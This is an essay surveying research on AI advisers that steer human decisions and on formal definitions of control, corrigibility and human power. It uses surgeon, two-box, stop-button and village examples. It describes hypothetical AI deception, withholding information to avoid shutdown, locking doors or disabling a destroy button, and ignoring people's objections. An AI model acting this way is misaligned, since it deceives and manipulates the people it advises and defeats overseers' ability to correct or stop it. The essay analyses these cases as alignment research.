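An adviser loses the most under this training, because it may have no way to earn its reward except through people's decisions. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested path-specific objectives in two small games. In one, a player who is usually strong but sometimes weak chooses whether to defend or retreat, and an opponent sees this choice and decides whether to attack. Ordinary training taught the player to bluff by defending when weak. When the researchers removed the effect on the opponent's decision from training, the player learned to retreat honestly when weak.

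In the other game, one player knows a number and the other has to guess it. The informed player earns a reward only through the guess, and one time in ten it would gain more from a wrong guess. When training removed the reward that came through the guess, the informed player learned nothing because it had no other reward to learn from. An alternative method, which rejected any strategy that failed a test for deception, produced the best honest play in both games. It had to check every possible situation, which is feasible only in games this small. The surgeon's AI is like the informed player whenever its report can affect the patient only through the surgeon's choice.

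Another method removes less of the incentive to steer people. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an AI on the reward for its next action plus an overseer's judgement of how useful that action will be later, and never on the later results. They use the same graphical test to prove that the AI has no incentive to control anything beyond the current step. In three test settings, two of them with language models, ordinary training taught the AI to earn high rewards through undesirable multi-step plans, and their method did not. Such plans returned when the approval depended on actual results instead of the overseer's judgement. In the surgeon's case, this method would remove any reward for frightening her this month to make her easier to persuade next month. It would not stop a single alarming report, because the AI still has an incentive to influence whoever approves its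 actions. The researchers also say it cannot prevent flattery within one reply.

*Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) applies a related idea in the opposite direction, to protect a language model's answers from pressure by its users. Its method holds the model's answer to what it would have been without the pressure, while letting the model respond to real evidence. In the paper's tests, the same disagreement from a user counts as evidence or as pressure depending on how reliable the user is said to be.

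An adviser's reward could similarly separate findings from wording. A hospital could base the reward on the choice the surgeon would have made after reading the same findings in plain words, rather than ignoring her choice altogether. In the earlier example, she operated with probability 0.6 after a plain report of spreading damage and 0.8 after an alarming one. An AI rewarded for operations would get credit for 0.6 in both cases, so it would gain by reporting the damage but not by dramatising it. This avoids the problem of the recanting witness, because the hospital only needs to know how she responds to plain reports, which it could learn from a randomised trial. The AI would still gain by inventing damage or leaving out a reassuring scan, so someone would have to check the findings separately.

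## Whether dependence on an influenced choice should count as human control

An AI that gains nothing by dramatising its findings still influences the surgeon, because she reads its reports before she decides. Training can remove the AI's motive for steering her, but that doesn't settle whether she controls the decisions she makes under its influence. One simple answer is that she does, because the choice is hers, and the other is that the AI's influence cancels her control.

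### The argument that it should

The case for counting her choice as control has three premises:

1. A person controls an outcome if it depends on their choice.
2. The operation depends on the surgeon's choice.
3. Every choice has causes, so a choice can give someone control even though something caused it.

If these are all true, the surgeon controls the operation whatever she read beforehand.

The operation does depend on her choice, since it happens if and only if she chooses it. The point about causes is also right, and it refutes the view that influence always removes control. But it doesn't show that every kind of influence leaves control intact, just as the fact that everything we eat affects our bodies doesn't show that nothing we eat is poisonous.

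The premise that dependence on a choice is enough for control is weak. Suppose no operation in a hospital can happen until a clerk enters it in the schedule. The clerk could refuse, but enters every order without reading it. Few people would say that the clerk controls which patients have surgery, because the clerk's preferences make no difference to the outcome. The power to refuse is useful only to a person who can tell when to use it, and a surgeon who has read a misleading report may be no better able to tell than the clerk.

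### The argument that it should not

The opposite case also has three premises:

1. The AI's report fixes the surgeon's choice.
2. The surgeon's choice fixes whether the operation happens.
3. Whoever fixes the choice on which an outcome depends controls the outcome, and the person who makes the choice does not.

The claim about the report is exaggerated, because in the original model the framed report changes her decision in only half of cases. A supporter of the argument could accept this and say that the AI controls only the cases in which its wording changed her decision.

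The claim that control passes back is harder to repair, because it has no stopping point. If control passes from the surgeon to the AI, it should also pass from the AI to the developer who trained it, and from the developer to whatever fixed the developer's decisions, until nobody controls anything. The claim also assumes that one agent loses control when another gains it. We have seen no reason to believe this, since the surgeon's and the AI's effects on the operation are not shares of a fixed total.

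### Two boxes

A smaller example shows which part of each argument is right. A prize is equally likely to be in the left box or the right box, and a person wants to pick the box that holds it. Without help, they succeed half the time. Now suppose they get advice from an AI that knows where the prize is, and they trust it completely. A truthful AI tells them where the prize is, so they always succeed. A steering AI wants them to pick the left box and says whatever will make them do so.

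Either AI could have sent the person to the other box with a different message, so in both cases the pick depends wholly on the message, and what the person gets depends wholly on the pick. Neither argument therefore distinguishes between the two AIs. If dependence on a choice is enough for control, the steered person is in control. If control passes back to whoever fixes the choice, the person with the truthful adviser loses control just when they become able to get what they want every time. Control would also pass back from the truthful AI to whoever hid the prize, because the AI's message depends on where the prize is.

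The difference appears when we change what the person wants. Suppose they would like to leave the prize for a friend, so they are now looking for the empty box. The truthful AI gives the same message as before and they pick the other box. The steering AI changes its message and they still pick the left one. We can add an AI that always lies about where the prize is:

| Adviser | Gets the prize when they want it | Gets the prize when they want the empty box | Difference |
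|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Truthful AI | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Steering AI | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Lying AI | 0% | 100% | −1 |

The last column is the total effect of the person's goal on the outcome:

P(prize | do(goal = prize)) − P(prize | do(goal = empty box)).

This suggests that a person controls an outcome to the extent that, if their goal had been different, their own choice would have changed the outcome to suit it. The Hoede–Bakker index applies a similar test to inclinations, but it is better to test goals, because an AI that points out a tumour may reverse a surgeon's inclination while helping her achieve her goal of treating the patient well.

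The words "through their own choice" keep what was right in the argument for human control. Suppose an AI reads a person's wishes from their face and moves the prize so that they get what they want whichever box they pick. The outcome always matches the person's goal, but the person doesn't control it, because their pick makes no difference.

The table also shows that the person has no control over the prize, either with the steering AI or without an adviser. But the steering AI also takes away their control over the pick. Without advice, a person with a hunch that the prize is on the left picks left if they want it and right if they don't. Their pick depends on what they want, even though the hunch is no better than chance. With the steering AI, they always pick the box it aims to have them pick, regardless of what they want. This could matter a great deal if, for example, opening the left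 box also sent money to the AI's developer.

To apply the criterion, we have to let the AI respond to the person's new goal. If we held its message fixed, the steered person would switch boxes when their goal changed, and we would miss the steering. Similarly, an AI that cannot find out what the person wants cannot adapt its message to their goal, so it does not know which message will send them to the left. People may therefore keep some control simply because an adviser does not know their goals.

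A hospital can't change a surgeon's goal to see what happens, but it can check whether her decisions still track what that goal requires. After fearful reports, one of the two surgeons compared earlier still operated much more often on patients who needed surgery than on those who didn't, while the other hardly distinguished between them. The reports had raised both surgeons' overall rates of operating by the same amount, but if both were trying to operate only when necessary, the first kept much more control.

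### When the AI changes the goal itself

Now suppose the steering AI never lies about the prize. When the prize is on the left, it makes sure the person wants the prize. When the prize is on the right, it persuades them that they would rather leave it for a friend. In both cases, it then tells them where the prize is. They pick the left box every time and get what they now want.

The result of the test depends on when we change the person's goal. If we change it after the AI has finished persuading, the person switches boxes and gets what they want, so they have full control. If we change it beforehand, the AI adjusts its persuasion and the person still picks the left box, so they have no control.

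Neither the goal a person had before being influenced nor the one they had afterward is the right measure of control in every case. If the later goal always counted, an AI could give people perfect control by making them want whatever it had planned. Always using the earlier goal would mean that nobody could change a person's mind about what matters without reducing their control, and an AI that served that goal could keep people pursuing ambitions they had outgrown.

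One possible answer is to apply the same test to the new goal by asking what that goal depends on. In the example, the goal depends on where the prize is and which box the AI prefers, and it would have been the same however much the person cared about the friend. Someone who honestly described the friend's money troubles could also make the person want to leave the prize, but that change would depend on whether the troubles were real and how much the person cared. An influenced goal is more plausibly the person's own when it depends on the facts and on their other concerns.

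This test helps more with a single act of persuasion than with an AI that talks to someone every day for years, because the AI could also change the person's other concerns, and the test would then have no independent starting point.

### Influence compared with what?

The criterion compares different goals under the same adviser, so it can measure a person's control without a reference action. We do need a reference action to judge whether the adviser increased or reduced that control. With the steering AI, the person's control over the prize is 0, the same as with no advice, whereas with truthful advice it is 1. An AI that tells the truth nine times in ten and steers the person the rest of the time gives them control of 0.9, which is 0.9 more than with no advice and 0.1 less than with truthful advice.

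The surgeon's case has the same difficulty. The framed report raises the probability of surgery by 0.5 compared with a plain report, but by only 0.3 compared with silence.

A hospital deciding whether to use the AI at all would naturally compare its report with silence. That comparison is poorly suited to judging the wording, because a surgeon without a report also lacks the findings. Here the findings, plainly stated, would have made the surgeon less likely to operate. The framing more than cancelled their effect, which the figure of 0.3 does not show. Silence may not be neutral either, because a surgeon used to receiving warnings could take the absence of a report as good news.

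A plain report contains the same findings, so the figure of 0.5 measures only the effect of the wording. Any wording frames the findings somehow, so somebody has to decide what counts as plain, but a hospital could ask a panel of surgeons to write the plain version before anyone knows how readers will respond to it.

We could also compare the AI with a typical adviser. If reports from similar systems led to surgery 60% of the time, and the framed report did so 80% of the time, the framed report's influence would be 0.2. This standard is practical because we can observe how other advisers behave, but the baseline changes when they do. If every developer adopted the framed style, the typical rate would rise to 80% and the measured influence would fall to zero, even though no surgeon would have regained any control.

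Comparing the surgeon's decisions with her prior inclinations can show the AI's influence on individual patients' cases. Suppose she leans towards surgery for half of her patients and the AI reverses her decision about every patient. She still operates on half, so comparing rates would show no influence, while comparing each decision with her inclination would show that the AI had changed every decision. However, her inclination can be badly informed, and this comparison doesn't distinguish between a decision changed by the discovery of a tumour and one changed by a groundless scare.

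For an adviser whose job is to inform, the plain report seems the best reference, because the adviser owed the surgeon one. An AI's developer can't excuse a slanted report by saying that the AI might have written nothing. Silence is a more suitable reference for a stranger who had no duty to advise. Choosing the reference therefore depends partly on a judgement about duties, which no causal model can supply.

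### Control as a working off switch

AI safety researchers have met the same problems in trying to define corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it without manipulating them. The definition that Carey and Everitt propose concerns a single correction, switching the AI off. The AI acts, a person decides whether to request a shutdown, and the AI acts again. Let H = 0 mean that the person requests a shutdown, S = 0 that the AI shuts down, and U the person's utility, with 0 as a neutral level. An AI is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

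- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, so the AI would shut down after any request, including one that would never have arisen naturally.
- **Vigilance:** the AI's conduct ensures that the person requests a shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, they would be better off on average without the AI.
- **Caution:** the person's expected utility if the AI shuts down is at least 0, so the AI can't make itself indispensable.

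Carey and Everitt prove that such an AI never leaves the person below the neutral level on average. Whenever shutting down would be better, a vigilant person asks for it and the AI obeys. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good as shutting down. Caution guarantees that shutting down is acceptable.

Vigilance rules out influence by its result, so inappropriate influence does not have to be defined. Whatever the AI says to the person, they must still request a shutdown when they need one. This makes the definition easier to test than one based on the AI's intentions.

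The definition is also closely connected to the two-box criterion. Carey and Everitt consider a chatbot whose users are equally likely to value or dislike talking to it. A conversation is worth 1 to those who value it and −1 to those who dislike it, and ending it is worth 0. One version leaves users alone and obeys them, which averages 1/2. Another manipulates all users into requesting the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they request. It also averages 1/2, because everyone still gets what they value. But if users came to care only about being obeyed, the second version would give them −1, and they would be better off without it. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to passing this kind of test for every change in people's values and behaviour that leaves them vigilant.

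Even so, the definition permits a good deal of steering. Carey and Everitt point out that an AI could cure cancer while also manipulating people into giving it more computing power. As long as people were better off with the AI than without it, a vigilant person would not need to switch it off. The steering AI in the two-box example would also meet the definition if shutting it down left the person to guess unaided. The person would get the prize half the time either way, so a vigilant person would never need to request a shutdown. Such a person controls whether the AI keeps advising them but not what it gets them to do.

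Carey and Everitt also conclude that a cautious AI that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown by withholding information. This seems too strong. Suppose letting the AI continue is worth 1 to the person in nine cases out of ten and −5 in the tenth. The AI knows which case it is in, but the cases look the same to the person. Letting it continue is worth 0.4 on average, so the person can count as vigilant without ever requesting a shutdown, and the AI can avoid shutdown in the bad cases by staying silent about them.

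Vigilance and caution are hard to put into practice because both refer to what is really good for the person. If developers could specify that, they could train the AI to pursue it directly and would have much less need for an off switch. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the person, or favouring actions with small or reversible effects.

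### Control as the ability to change the AI

Alexander Turner's *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* (2021) takes a broader view of correction. It measures how far people can change an AI's policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation. The measure is

max I(human's policy now; AI's policy at a later time n),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about the other, and the maximum is over all probability distributions for the human's policy. If a person could reliably install any of four policies, the measure would be log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the AI prevented all changes, or manipulated the person into installing the same policy whatever they had set out to do, it would be 0.

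Turner uses this idea to separate persuasion from manipulation. The effect of an honest argument depends on what people want, so a person who likes red shoes buys red ones and a person who likes blue shoes buys blue ones. If a person buys red shoes regardless of their goals, somebody has manipulated them. This is another form of the two-box criterion. Turner adds that persuasion does not lower the measure, because people could presumably ignore it if they tried. It is doubtful that readers could ignore a report when they can't tell that it is false or selective.

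Mutual information measures how strongly the outcome depends on what a person wants, but not whether they get it. An AI that always did the opposite of what people asked would score as well as one that obeyed. Similarly, the lying AI's advice makes the outcome depend on the person's goal as strongly as the truthful AI's advice does. Turner notices this problem, and also that an AI could score highly by killing the person just before making the change they had requested.

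A commenter on the post adds that the measure ignores how good the available policies are. If there are 10³⁰ good policies and 10⁵⁰ bad ones, free choice among the good ones scores about 100 bits and free choice among the bad ones about 166. An AI that lets people choose only among harmful policies would therefore score higher than one that lets them choose only among good ones.

Taking the maximum over human policies causes another problem. In *tailcalled comments on Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, the pseudonymous writer tailcalled imagines a person locked in a box with a computer that can reprogram the AI completely, but only after they enter a password. Some human policy includes typing the right password, so the person seems to have enormous influence even if they don't know it. The AI could also respond only to policies that no human would follow. A surgeon's right to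 refuse has a similar weakness if using it requires knowledge she has no way of getting. Turner replies that the measure captures only part of corrigibility and that he never meant it as a solution.

### Imposing the human's wishes by hand

Tailcalled's own proposal, in *Stop button*, avoids defining manipulation, because the AI could use any form of it that the designers forgot to include. The proposal calculates the AI's reward in two imagined situations. In one, an intervention makes people try to press a stop button, and the AI earns reward if the button is pressed and it shuts down. In the other, an intervention ensures that nobody tries to press the button, and the AI earns reward for doing its normal job. The AI gains nothing by frightening or reassuring people, because the interventions fix what they want whatever it does. Human control here is a causal connection from people's wishes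 to what happens, as in the two-box criterion. Like a path-specific objective, the method removes the reward for changing those wishes.

Real people's wishes depend on what the AI does. In the *Stop button* discussion, a critic raises this objection with an AI that starts building a device to kill everyone. People are horrified and want to switch it off, but the AI locks the doors. It defers only to wishes imposed by an intervention, and its own conduct caused these. Tailcalled answers that the AI has no special way to tell imposed wishes from those its conduct caused. In training, people would sometimes want to stop it because its conduct gave them good reason, so it would learn to let them.

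For a stop button this may be enough, because the AI shuts down at the first sign that someone wants it to. But in *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, tailcalled accepts that the method breaks down when people need continuous control. Suppose an AI orders food for a meeting. In training, people talk at random moments about a food that an intervention has chosen for them, and the AI earns reward for providing it. In actual use, they object just after it suggests something they consider unethical. One such objection could be a coincidence, but if it happens repeatedly, the AI can work out that its suggestions are causing the objections. The objections are therefore not evidence of the independent preference it learned to serve.

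Training would do little to prevent this. If an objection followed a suggestion by chance one time in ten, five in a row would happen once in 100,000 sequences. An AI that ignored people after five such objections would therefore lose almost no reward in training, and would still ignore them in practice.

If only uninfluenced choices count as human control, an AI can disregard every wish that people form in response to it, including their objections to what it is doing. Human control is largely meant to let people react to an AI's behaviour, so a definition has to give weight to at least some of the wishes that the behaviour causes.

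### An AI that freezes for a minute

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes that an AI's overriding objective should be to empower chosen people to guide, correct and control it. Harms had earlier tried to express such an objective mathematically. He measures people's power by how much better the outcome is, by their own values, when they act on those values than when they act on random ones. By this measure, a queen has no power over her dinner if her servants read her face and always bring her favourite dish, whatever she orders.

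The measure averages over a fixed range of values that people might have, so an AI that maximised it would have no reason to leave their actual values alone. Harms adds a penalty for changing them. The penalty needs a baseline, and an AI that never acts is a bad one because people would presumably replace it with one that did something. If the replacement would have changed their values, the real AI would have a reason to make the same changes.

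Harms therefore suggests a reference that covers only the present moment. If the AI had a tiny chance each minute, say 1 in 10³⁰, of freezing and doing nothing, we could compare people's values now with what they would be if it had just frozen. This is close to asking what people currently value when the AI isn't acting on them, and it leaves the AI free to protect people from manipulation by others if they ask.

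The comparison works for sudden changes but not for slow ones, because its baseline includes the effects of whatever the AI did in earlier minutes. Suppose each report raises the surgeon's rate of choosing to operate by 0.1 percentage points. After 500 reports, her rate has risen from 30% to 80%, but each comparison shows a change of only 0.1 points. The penalty also applies to welcome changes. Harms admits that it would discourage an AI from teaching people the history of philosophy.

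Harms has since rejected the formula for a more serious reason. It subtracts a baseline from the value people get, so an AI could score well by making the baseline terrible. In the situations that actually arise, where people's actions match their values, this could mean ruining the world for them. He still defends corrigibility as an aim.

### Control as the number of goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoid the question of what people really want by considering everything they might want. For each possible goal g, let V(g) be the probability that a person who pursued it would attain it, given the limits of their knowledge and reasoning and the likely behaviour of everyone else, including the AI. With the authors' preferred settings, the person's power is

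W = log₂ Σ V(g)², summing over all possible goals.

Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable options. In the two-box example, the possible goals are getting the prize and leaving it. With the truthful AI, the person can be sure of achieving either, so W = log₂(1 + 1) = 1. Without advice, each succeeds half the time, so W = log₂(¼ + ¼) = −1. W is also −1 with the steering AI. An AI that maximised W would therefore have a reason to tell the person where the prize is, even if it didn't know whether they wanted it.

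Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated world where a locked door stood between a person and their goal. In all five training runs, the AI learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, though nobody had told it where the person wanted to go. Heitzig and Potham also expect such an AI to commit itself in advance, for example by labelling its buttons. A person with two unlabelled buttons can choose between them but can't use the choice to get what they want.

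Because the measure ignores people's actual goals, an AI that maximised it would have no reason to talk them into easier ones. But it would also have little reason to avoid changing their goals, as long as the full range of possible goals remained just as attainable.

People's power over the world can also conflict with their control over the AI. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* derives a similar measure from formal axioms and analyzes an AI with a pause button and a destroy button. The AI would usually leave the pause button working, unless it expected people to press it too often or to lose too much without its help. It would usually disable the destroy button, because the AI's destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. Carey and Everitt's obedience condition would forbid the AI from disabling that button.

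Both papers acknowledge that the AI might manipulate what people believe about one another. Suppose two villages share a reservoir, and each would take too much water if it thought it could get away with it. The AI falsely tells each village that the other is watching and will retaliate. Both villages hold back, the water lasts, and everyone can attain more of their possible goals. The researchers say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase people's overall power. They suggest that penalising the AI when people's beliefs about others' behaviour differ from what it expects could discourage this kind of lie.

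The villages are also a problem for the two-box criterion. The villagers' lives depend more on their own goals than they would have without the lie, so by that criterion they have gained control. They have gained control over how they use the water, but not over the arrangement that preserves the water. They can't decide to keep or end that arrangement because they don't know about it, and it lasts only as long as the AI keeps deceiving them. If not being deceived is one of their possible goals, the lie puts that goal out of reach, but that loss would hardly affect a sum over thousands of goals.
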